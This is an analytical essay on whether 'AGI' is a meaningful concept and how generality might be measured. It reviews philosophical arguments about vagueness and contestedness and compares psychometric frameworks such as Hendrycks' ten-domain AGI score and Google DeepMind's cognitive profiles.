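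The square root measures spread, much like a standard deviation. An agent that gets everything right up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5, a spread of zero and infinite generality. Another agent gets half the tasks right at every difficulty up to 10, perhaps because it knows half the subjects extremely well and the rest not at all. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality only 0.2. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to humans, other animals and AI systems, and found that a very specialised agent can have high capability and a less capable one can be very general.

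The five-family example gives a clearer result under this measure. Suppose each family has tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.7 means getting every task right up to difficulty 0.7. Capability is then the unweighted mean score, which is 0.70 for the human and 0.68 for the model. The human's spread is zero and the model's is about 0.39, so the human is far more general. Counting the first three families double raises the model's capability to 0.80, above the human's 0.70, but the human is still more general because the model's spread is about 0.35 and the human's remains zero.

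Part of that stability comes from the difficulty scale, which the example assumed was the same for all five families. If testers define difficulty by how many people fail a task, a typical person will tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones in every family, and so will look general almost by construction. An AI system that finds different things hard will look uneven on the same scale. This is a milder form of the circularity that Goldfeder and colleagues complained about. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on the choice of difficulty function. Testers could, for example, count the steps a solution needs instead, but they would then have to defend comparing a step in a proof with a step in cooking dinner.

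Because the metric separates breadth from level so completely, an agent can also, oddly, score as less general than one that can do less. Suppose one agent gets everything right up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while a second matches it and also gets half the tasks right between 5 and 15. The second agent's capability is 10 instead of 5, but its spread is 5, so its generality is 0.2 while the first agent's is infinite. If "more general" meant a higher score on this metric, humans could remain more general than an AI system that matched them on every task they can do and also did many that they can't.

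## Philosophical arguments: whether a vague concept stays useful at close range

The third premise of the gap argument is that an observable difference makes a target meaningful, even if nobody can define the target exactly. Many ordinary words are useful without an exact definition. Nobody can say how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, but the word is useful because most heads are easy to classify. Philosophers call a word vague if it has clear cases on both sides and doubtful ones in between. An ambiguous word, like "bank", has separate meanings. If "AGI" is only vague, people who disagree about it are setting different thresholds on the same scale, but if it is ambiguous, they may be pursuing different goals without knowing it.

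### The cloud and the road

Helen Toner argues that "AGI" used to be a helpful term and no longer is. She grants that many useful concepts, including love and justice, are fuzzy. People could ignore the differences between definitions of AGI while they expected AI to improve evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human level, because a system that met one definition would soon meet the rest. But AI turned out to be far better than humans at some tasks and far worse at others, so it could meet some definitions years before others. Toner thinks today's best systems meet some definitions but not all. One person who hears "AGI" may now think of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another may think of AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third of a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

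The philosopher Kit Fine's 1975 account of vagueness, now a standard one, helps make Toner's point exact. On this view, a sentence is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the vague word precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise has no settled truth value. In 2005, "we have AGI" was false on every reasonable definition. If Toner is right about current systems, it is now true on some definitions and false on others, so it is unsettled. But "a chatbot is closer to AGI than a spam filter is" remains true on all of them, so Toner seems to go too far when she says the word no longer indicates even a rough direction.

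Her evidence is that people who are supposed to recognize AGI on sight disagree about whether it has arrived. Serious people announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists a similar problem, the "Illusion of Consensus", among six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One of Toner's readers remembered both main terms having fairly standard meanings a decade ago: AGI did everything as well as the average human, and superintelligence did everything as well as all of humanity. The reader's explanation for the disagreement was that people with something to gain had since blurred the terms. That may be partly right, but Gubrud's definition differed from Goertzel and Pennachin's long before there was much to gain.

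In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the approach to AGI with a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination is real, but it becomes more ambiguous as the driver gets closer. "The Bay Area" is a good answer to the question of where someone is driving when they are in Chicago, but a poor one when they are in Vacaville, about 55 miles from San Francisco. Vacaville is in one of the nine counties that planners count as the Bay Area, so by their definition the driver has arrived, but a passenger who came to see the Golden Gate Bridge would not consider the trip finished.

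Irving and Toner agree that a vague concept like AGI becomes harder to apply as AI gets closer to it. The driving analogy shows that even endless disputes over whether AGI has arrived don't imply that the term never referred to anything. Toner's view is consistent with this, since she thinks the concept was useful twenty years ago. She thinks people now need more precise terms to communicate, so she recommends naming specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research. Their conclusions would conflict only if someone argued that because AGI refers to something real, people should keep using the term as they did before.

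The comparison assumes that the different definitions of "AGI" are near one another. A driver who reaches Oakland is close to San Francisco, but a system that can do most paid work may be no closer to learning as efficiently as a child. If the definitions lie in different directions, "AGI" was always partly ambiguous, and people in 2005 didn't notice because the directions looked the same from so far away. That was enough to make the word useful then, but it would not be enough now, even though some gap between humans and AI remains.

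### Naming capacities instead

Another response is to ask about particular capacities instead of whether a system is general. Language models unexpectedly complicated the original contrast between AGI and AI built for single tasks. Developers can train one model for an enormous range of tasks, but models that did well on doctoral-level science exams also lost repeatedly at noughts and crosses without working out how to stop losing. "General" had covered two abilities that usually go together in people: being trainable for many tasks, and working out an unfamiliar task on the spot. Since an AI system can have the first without much of the second, it is more informative to ask about each. It may also be safer, because a system with very uneven abilities could be dangerous long before it matched people at everything, and anyone watching only for AGI might miss it.

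Defenders of the term "AGI" reply that people still need to distinguish general from narrow AI. Many useful systems only detect fraud or sort images, and a company that makes only image generators has a different aim from one that wants to build a machine with the abilities of a clever person. The example of fraud detectors and image sorters supports only the distinction between general and narrow AI, and today's chatbots already count as general under it. The comparison of the two companies gives the term more support, because the second company is aiming at something it doesn't yet have.

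They also say that people stretch the word for publicity because it marks an important difference, so abandoning it would be the wrong response to misuse. Using it doesn't prevent anyone from studying particular capacities either. Both points seem right, but they show only that keeping the word does little harm.

A better reason to keep the concept is that a system's combined abilities can matter more than any one of them. Someone may want to know whether those abilities together let the system handle about as broad a range of problems as a person can, by whatever means. Separate scores aren't enough to determine this without a rule for combining them. "AGI" is a rough name for satisfying one such rule, and people who drop the word will still need the rule.

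### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models were already AGI. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, despite its limits. They gave four reasons why others hesitate: doubts about how to measure AGI, loyalty to other theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, thinks their claim has merit and that only the doubts about measurement are a good objection. He calls the other three reasons straw men, though he admits that most objections to generative AI fall under one of them.

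*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, February 2026) gives a more detailed version of the claim. Two philosophers, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, wrote it with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Like the gap argument, it begins with clear cases, such as humans and pocket calculators, instead of a sharp test. It defines general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. The clear cases determine how much is sufficient.

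Chen and colleagues then argue that a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every subject, work the way a human mind does or exceed human ability. Requiring perfection or mastery of every subject would rule out every person alive. Erika Johnson lists the four rejected requirements in an article for the University of California. Chen and colleagues instead judge AI as people judge one another, by accumulating evidence from behaviour, which they sort into three tiers.

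- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. It takes its name from Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a human in a typed conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at their university reported that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
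- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that leading language models reach the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Johnson. (LLMs are large language models.)

Even if this is right, AI may still be less general than a person. Two systems can both have *sufficient* breadth although one has more, just as two people can both be fluent in French although one has a much larger vocabulary. Chen and colleagues claim that AI has passed a threshold, whereas the gap argument's second premise is a comparison between AI and humans, so both can be true. Still, AGI already exists under the Nature definition, while under the ARC Prize Foundation's it can't exist until the gap has closed.

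Sympathetic readers have dealt with this by adding an adjective, as Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here* does in the title. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, objects that the Nature article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of science-fiction androids and superintelligence. The post describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, which AI has in one sense and lacks in another.

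In the discussion at Daily Nous, two other critics, Will Conner and Elisa Freschi, examined how Chen and colleagues answer standard objections to calling AI intelligent.

| Supposed requirement | Answer in the Nature article | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A body | People would call an alien that spoke only by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't reduce his intelligence | Conner: the alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, and Hawking had a body and goals of his own |
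| Goals of its own | The Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent, though it only answered questions | Conner: general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations |
| Not making things up | Humans have false memories and biases, and state them with confidence | Freschi: models make completely different kinds of mistakes |
| Learning from few examples | A chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed a single year | Freschi: infants learn language from so much less data that they must be doing something different |

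The chess example shows only that a slow learner can reach the same level at chess as a quick one. Anyone guessing which of the two masters would be better at an unfamiliar game after a month would choose the quick learner. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, this difference in how quickly they learn is what matters.

In the same discussion, Daniel Story pointed out an apparent inconsistency. The article starts from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later calls the demand for a body a human-centred bias. Story argued that if human tasks set the standard, it should include controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could answer that they offered the informal definition only as a starting point. Their final definition, which replaces "almost all" with "sufficient", is much easier to meet.

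In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse those who say AGI has arrived of redefining the term. They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that benchmark scores can't establish this competence because developers often train systems on the tests or on very similar material. Goertzel and Pennachin's early definition supports them on flexibility and autonomy, since it includes both. But Legg and Hutter's formula, which they also cite, sets no threshold, so it is harder to show that AI fails the original standard. They add that language models lack persistent goals and struggle with long tasks. This describes the models available when they wrote, and later models could overcome these limits without affecting the rest of the argument.

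### Which human is a fair comparison

Chen and colleagues argue that it is unfair to demand of a machine what we wouldn't demand of a person. Definitions of AGI often do this by accident. "Anything a human can do" includes both working out general relativity and writing *Hamlet*, which took two different people. As with the expert standard, no person meets this definition, and it is odd for a definition of general intelligence to exclude every known example. The wording also makes AGI sound like an ordinary human level of ability while requiring far more.

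Others think a definition of AGI is useless if most people satisfy it. Most people don't make scientific breakthroughs, and people hoped or feared that AGI would. Someone who has read for years about AGI as a danger to humanity will expect the word to refer to a machine that can make them. But many writers already had a separate word for such a machine. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger is called *Superintelligence*, which he defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.

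A possible compromise is to compare the machine with a median adult who has had a month's training in the task. Much of the world's population can't play chess, but most people could learn to play passably, so it seems fair to expect the same of a general machine. This standard is based on what people can learn rather than what they already know, which fits the gap argument's first premise well.

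It also matters whether a machine is compared with one person or many. In the most natural sense, humans became able to fly to the Moon in the 1960s. In another sense they could do it in the Stone Age, since they had much the same brains and lacked only the right surroundings. In a third sense they still can't, because no individual could design and build a Moon rocket alone. A test that gives a machine a list of questions and no help treats it like that individual, so it would be unfair to compare its score with what a whole civilisation has achieved.

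Fairness can also be a reason to judge AI more strictly. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, notes that AI has memory, data and energy that no person has. The contributor therefore thinks Chen and colleagues are too generous in excusing AI from matching experts on the grounds that no human masters every discipline. The contributor likens this to comparing a projectile from a huge cannon with a bird and claiming to have achieved flight. A fairer test might be whether the machine equals a human who uses the same energy and space.

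Whether to adjust for resources depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone studying how minds learn should adjust for them, which is why Chollet divides by prior knowledge and experience. A company that needs a contract translated has no reason to care how much text the translator once read, although it may care how much the electricity costs.

Another contributor to Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether a language model is intelligent. The contributor argues that nothing in nature separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one conversation from another, the way bodies separate Kant from Marx. Testers can still compare people with AI by specifying a particular model with particular tools. But the problem affects claims of parity with humans, because a company could describe several specialised programs as one system by giving them a single name.

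Hassabis's example of continual learning, which nearly every adult can do, supports the gap argument much better than the fact that no AI system matches Einstein. Hardly any humans match Einstein either, so that fact doesn't show that humans are more general than AI.

### Behaviour and what produces it

Some philosophers object to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. At Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin described a giant look-up table that lists a suitable reply to anything a person might type. It could pass any typed test, but the only intelligence involved would belong to the people who compiled it. No such table could exist, because an alphabet of 30 symbols allows $30^{1000}$, or about $10^{1477}$, messages of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin replies that this doesn't matter, because if an unintelligent system could produce the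 right outputs in principle, then outputs alone can't prove intelligence.

He also thinks it is reasonable, not biased, to consider where behaviour comes from. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but has to check more closely after learning that many people are making convincing imitations.

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to Nature, argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat humans and language models as black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism explains what the models do without any appeal to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the mechanism couldn't fully explain.

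If explaining a system's behaviour by its workings showed that it wasn't intelligent, no machine could qualify, because a complete account of any machine's workings explains its behaviour. Humans would also stop counting as intelligent if neuroscience ever explained their behaviour. And knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it solves an equation. Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

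Salvaggio finds the reasoning circular, because engineers design language models to produce the signs that people treat as evidence of thought. He prefers to say that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law. But he concedes that the phrase adds little in some cases, because a machine that behaves as if it can write code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The philosopher Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, says the Nature article begs the question, because one must first settle what intelligence is and how to detect it.

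These objections matter a great deal when asking whether a machine thinks, but less to the gap argument, which is about the range of tasks a system can do or learn. A look-up table that could do everything people do would close that gap without thinking. Goertzel rejected "strong AI" as a book title partly to avoid the question of whether machines think.

How a system produces its behaviour becomes relevant when it helps to predict what the system will do next. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same final classifications as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers, even when the uncertainty was explicit in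 the material. Agreement on ordinary cases may therefore be weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones. A list of tasks that both people and models can do might make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

### Strange intelligence

A deeper objection is that AI does not rise along a single scale from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts, as when people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. It is vague because, as in the five-family example, equally plausible ways of combining scores give different results. It is arguably unprincipled because apes presumably have general intelligence too, yet nobody uses them as the standard.

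They call an intelligence more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. Like Gopnik, they doubt that a single ability underlies all of this. For example, human vision and solving verbal puzzles both require complex processing, but that is no reason to group them together.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is the strangest yet, and they expect it to combine superhuman ability with surprising errors, even within a single domain.

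Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image-recognition programs. Researchers can make a program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Critics take this as proof that the program understands nothing, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features that are in the data and that humans can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a mistake no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, by itself reveals only a blind spot. Nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. The same caution applies to successes. Doing well on an IQ test may go with other abilities in humans, but that is no reason to expect those abilities in a machine.

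Humans can be more general than an AI even if there is no single scale for measuring generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than humans on almost any plausible measure. They describe language models as arguably still considerably narrower than humans, depending on how one divides up tasks.

Their view is a bigger problem for using AGI as a target. They expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as AI's architecture differs from ours, even over machines that are extremely proficient at most of what professors value. If so, people may always find something they can do that AI can't. AGI would then never arrive by Kamradt's test, although AI might still transform science and most kinds of work. The word would still have a meaning, as the gap argument says, but few people would have reason to wait for the event it describes. The philosopher Susan Schneider,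 whose work they build on, warns that anyone who expects humanlike AI to come before superintelligence could be caught off guard.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, would discard the idea of general intelligence. In a post quoted by 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), she compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Phlogiston was supposed to be the hidden cause of burning, and chemists gave it up when they found a better explanation. Like Gopnik's objection, her comparison counts against general intelligence as a hidden cause of success on many tasks, but not against breadth, which only describes that success.

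### An essentially contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a name to concepts such as art and democracy, which people dispute endlessly without being confused about them. He called them essentially contested. His main conditions were these:

- The concept is evaluative, so applying it credits something with an achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably disagree about which matter most.
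- New circumstances can change what the concept covers.
- Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and defends its own use against theirs.
- All sides trace the concept back to a shared example whose authority they accept.

Gallie also thought that the competition between sides could help to preserve or improve the original achievement.

J. E. Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's idea to AGI in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. He finds several of Gallie's features in "intelligence" and "general intelligence" but leaves open whether the rival sides share an example. He argues that even a partial fit suggests that more evidence about what AI can do won't end the dispute by itself. He then compares how six positions treat the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task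 performance supported the claim, but three others, based on Google DeepMind's levels, psychological testing and learning efficiency, did not. Under an economic definition, the claim couldn't be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sixth position didn't allow a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement but doesn't measure how widespread it is.

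Humans are an obvious candidate for the shared example. Chen and colleagues treat them as the clearest case of general intelligence and emphasise their breadth of competence, while the ARC Prize Foundation measures AI against them and emphasises how quickly they learn. Supporters of democracy might similarly differ over whether to emphasise elections or equality. But LeCun denies that humans are general at all, so not every side accepts the example. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) traces the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting values, which fits Gallie's account but does not depend on it.

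That independence is useful because philosophers also disagree about Gallie's account. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a book-length study of Gallie's thesis, Pennanen (2021) says that the thesis was obscure from the start and that attempts to show that essentially contested concepts exist have arguably failed. A long dispute may continue because the concept is essentially contested, or only because nobody has separated its meanings.

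David Chalmers has proposed testing whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. Instead of "AGI", the ARC Prize Foundation could say "learns as efficiently as a human", and Chen and colleagues could say "has sufficient breadth and depth". They might then agree about which systems fit each description, which would end their dispute over whether AGI has arrived. If they still disagreed about which description should guide research or alarm the public, they would be disagreeing about values, and defining AGI would not settle that.

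## Psychological tests applied to humans and AI systems

Replacing "AGI" with a plainer description, such as "has sufficient breadth and depth", helps only if someone can check which systems fit it. Psychologists have made similar checks on people for more than a century. In the field of psychometrics, they design tests of mental abilities and study how the scores relate to one another. In 2025 and 2026, two groups of AI researchers drew on this work to compare machines with humans.

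In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the *g* factor to explain why people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Krakauer reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that one common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. Psychologists still disagree about why the scores correlate. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson answered that scores would correlate without such an energy if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

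John Carroll's 1993 survey of this research arranged abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow ones such as memory span at the bottom. Psychologists later combined his scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which has shaped most major intelligence tests since the late 1990s. One account of the model lists 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

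### Ten abilities, ten marks each

Hendrycks and colleagues left *g* out of their "AGI score". They adapted ten broad abilities from the middle layer and made each worth 10 percent of the score. The table gives two OpenAI models' marks out of ten for each ability, so each column adds up to the model's total percentage.

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
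| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
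| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Psychologists settled on the structure behind this list before the dispute over AGI began. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that this prevents anyone from quietly dropping a domain after seeing a favoured system fail it. Hendrycks and colleagues later chose the weights and the adapted tests.

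Most marks depend on passing a threshold. A model gets both marks for science if it earns the top grade in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on the Advanced Placement exams that American high school students take. For inductive reasoning, the testers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the rule behind a pattern and picks the missing piece. They present the puzzles once as pictures and once in words. On each version, a model gets no marks for scoring below the human median, one mark from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two marks above that.

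Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase questions and try similar new ones to detect models that have trained on the test material. They usually treat a high score on a published dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Much of this testing requires judgment, and they accept that two graders could give the same model different total scores.

A score of 100 percent requires more than Hendrycks and colleagues' phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Only about one person in ten would get full points for induction. On each of the ten speed tests, a system has to match the average well-educated adult, so many well-educated adults would fail any given one. Three points are for producing images and short videos, such as a clip of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no person can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100 percent describes a "highly proficient" individual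 who has mastered every area. GPT-5's 43-point shortfall therefore overstates its distance from an ordinary graduate, who would also lose points.

Other choices favour AI systems. The CHC model also covers smell, touch, awareness of one's own movements, and motor skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out because they wanted to measure minds rather than bodies. If they had added these four as equally weighted domains and GPT-5 had scored zero on them, its total would have been 57 out of 140, or about 41 percent.

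### Where GPT-5 lost its marks

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage.

The storage tests resemble things people do every week. A tester gives the system some information, exposes it to about 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the information in a new session with internet search switched off. The system might have to name a person whose face it saw, retell the plot of a film, or apply a learned cipher. Other tests check whether it still follows a user's preferences a week later, such as how to sign off emails to a partner. Many people would fail a few of the tests, such as recalling 10 to 20 words with 90 percent accuracy after two days, but nearly every adult can remember roughly what happened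 in a film they saw at the weekend.

GPT-5 failed because it doesn't learn from use. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that such models stop learning when their training ends and start afresh in each session. (Khoja also co-wrote the Hendrycks paper.) Developers partly make up for this with a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call using a strength to cover for a missing ability a "capability contortion". Relying on a long context window is expensive, and they say it doesn't scale to tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

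GPT-5 also got none of the four marks for avoiding invented facts. To earn them, a model has to give false answers to fewer than 5 percent of the very specific factual questions in SimpleQA, without searching the internet. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 percent. It also failed the test of adaptation, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. That test comes closer than most of the others to measuring how someone learns something unfamiliar, but it is worth only one mark.

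Because the thresholds are strict, a model can improve a lot and still score zero. To earn marks for visual reasoning, it must score more than 80 percent on each of several tests, including a spatial reasoning test called SPACE. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of SPACE, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 43.8 percent, GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent, and humans averaged 88.9 percent. GPT-5 got no marks for visual reasoning, although it had closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and the human average.

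These totals describe AI in 2025. In August 2026 the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) relied on the same two figures. A newer model could score much higher, so the 57 percent score doesn't show how close AI is to AGI now. Hassabis has named memory and continual learning among the abilities AI still lacks. This is his opinion rather than a test result, but it suggests that GPT-5's greatest weakness may remain in newer models.

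### What a total conceals

A system that gets nine out of ten marks in every domain scores 90 percent, the same as a system that gets full marks in every domain except memory storage, where it gets zero. But the second system would retain nothing from a conversation once it ended. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and recommend publishing the marks for each domain along with the total.

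In a close parallel from human medicine, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953, yet his IQ remained above average. He needed care for the rest of his life.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes changing the average instead. If $a_i$ is the share of the marks that a system gets in domain $i$, a family of averages has the form

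$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} a_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary mean, in which a strength fully makes up for a weakness. As $p$ gets smaller, low scores count for more. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. As $p$ approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

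The geometric mean still gives the even system 90 percent but gives the forgetful one zero. However, it is too sensitive to small changes near zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is also zero, but a single mark for memory storage would have raised it to about 49 percent, while raising the ordinary total only from 57 to 58 percent. The proposal is to calculate the average for many values of $p$ and combine the results. This reduces the dependence on any one value, but somebody still has to choose the range, much as people ranking breadth have to choose weights.

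The cutoff in Khoja's forecast partly avoids the problem. He gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these figures. A system scoring above 95 percent has lost fewer than five marks in total, so it must have more than half the marks for memory storage, but it could still be quite forgetful.

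### Google DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's 2023 grid, Levels of AGI, had a separate scale for autonomy but no list of tasks. Its newer framework, by Burnell and colleagues in 2026, aims to identify the abilities such a list should cover and provide a procedure for testing people and machines on them. They criticise earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks framework, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

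Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition includes knowing how far to trust one's own thinking. Executive functions include planning, resisting an impulse and switching between approaches. The two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to measure it separately.

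They propose three stages of testing:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, vary the format and difficulty, and have an independent party check the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a high school education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same access to tools.
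3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its profile.

Burnell and colleagues also want testers to report how uncertain each figure is, because a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

A profile shows which faculties a system lacks, but it doesn't settle what counts as parity with humans. One of their hypothetical systems scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Most people don't meet that standard, though it sounds ordinary. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities do correlate, which raises that figure, but if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would still be only about one in 11.

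Burnell and colleagues write that a system lagging behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "lagging" means being below the median, most humans fail this standard too. A more informative question is how far below the median the system is. Being at the 40th percentile for attention is unremarkable, but a system with a worse memory than 99 percent of people lacks something that almost everyone has.

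The two frameworks might also score the same machine differently. Suppose a chatbot saves notes about its users in a file and looks them up a week later. Burnell and colleagues would probably give it credit for memory, since they test a whole system with its built-in tools and take no position on how it stores information. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the file another contortion, because they argue that retrieving facts from a database can't replace memory that changes with experience. The difference doesn't matter to a user who only wants the chatbot to remember a nut allergy, but it becomes important if the chatbot has to get better at a job over several months, which requires more than looking up what it was told.

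Burnell and colleagues see a risk in their own approach. If a system searches the internet for a historical date, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They say the people in the sample should at least have the same tools as the system.

The profiles in their paper are invented examples, because good private tests don't yet exist for much of the list. In March 2026 Google DeepMind announced a competition to help create them on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due on June 1. Even excellent winning tests would be only a step towards the first stage, and the comparison with people would remain unfinished.

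### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

A student who secretly uses a calculator in a mental arithmetic exam may get the same mark as a student who doesn't, but the mark no longer shows how well the first student can add. The calculator breaks what psychologists call measurement invariance, which requires the relation between an ability and people's answers to stay the same from one group to another. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that psychologists check for measurement invariance even when they use a test on a new group of people, and that researchers can't assume it holds for language models.

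*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) takes the objection further. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population, and its scores may not mean the same thing outside that population. The paper concludes that treating an AI system's score as strong evidence of a humanlike trait mistakes what kind of thing the system is, and that researchers should build new tests for AI from scratch.

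Much of the evidence comes from tests of personality and attitudes. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and morality, and warns that a model could score low on sexism and still behave in a biased way. This is less of a problem for tests of ability, which require a model to do something, such as solve an unfamiliar equation, rather than describe itself.

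Tests of ability can also mislead when an AI system reaches correct answers through shortcuts. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes findings that top reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 matched human accuracy but often used shortcut rules that the test designers had not intended. These rules may fail when the questions change, in which case the score would exaggerate how widely the ability applies.

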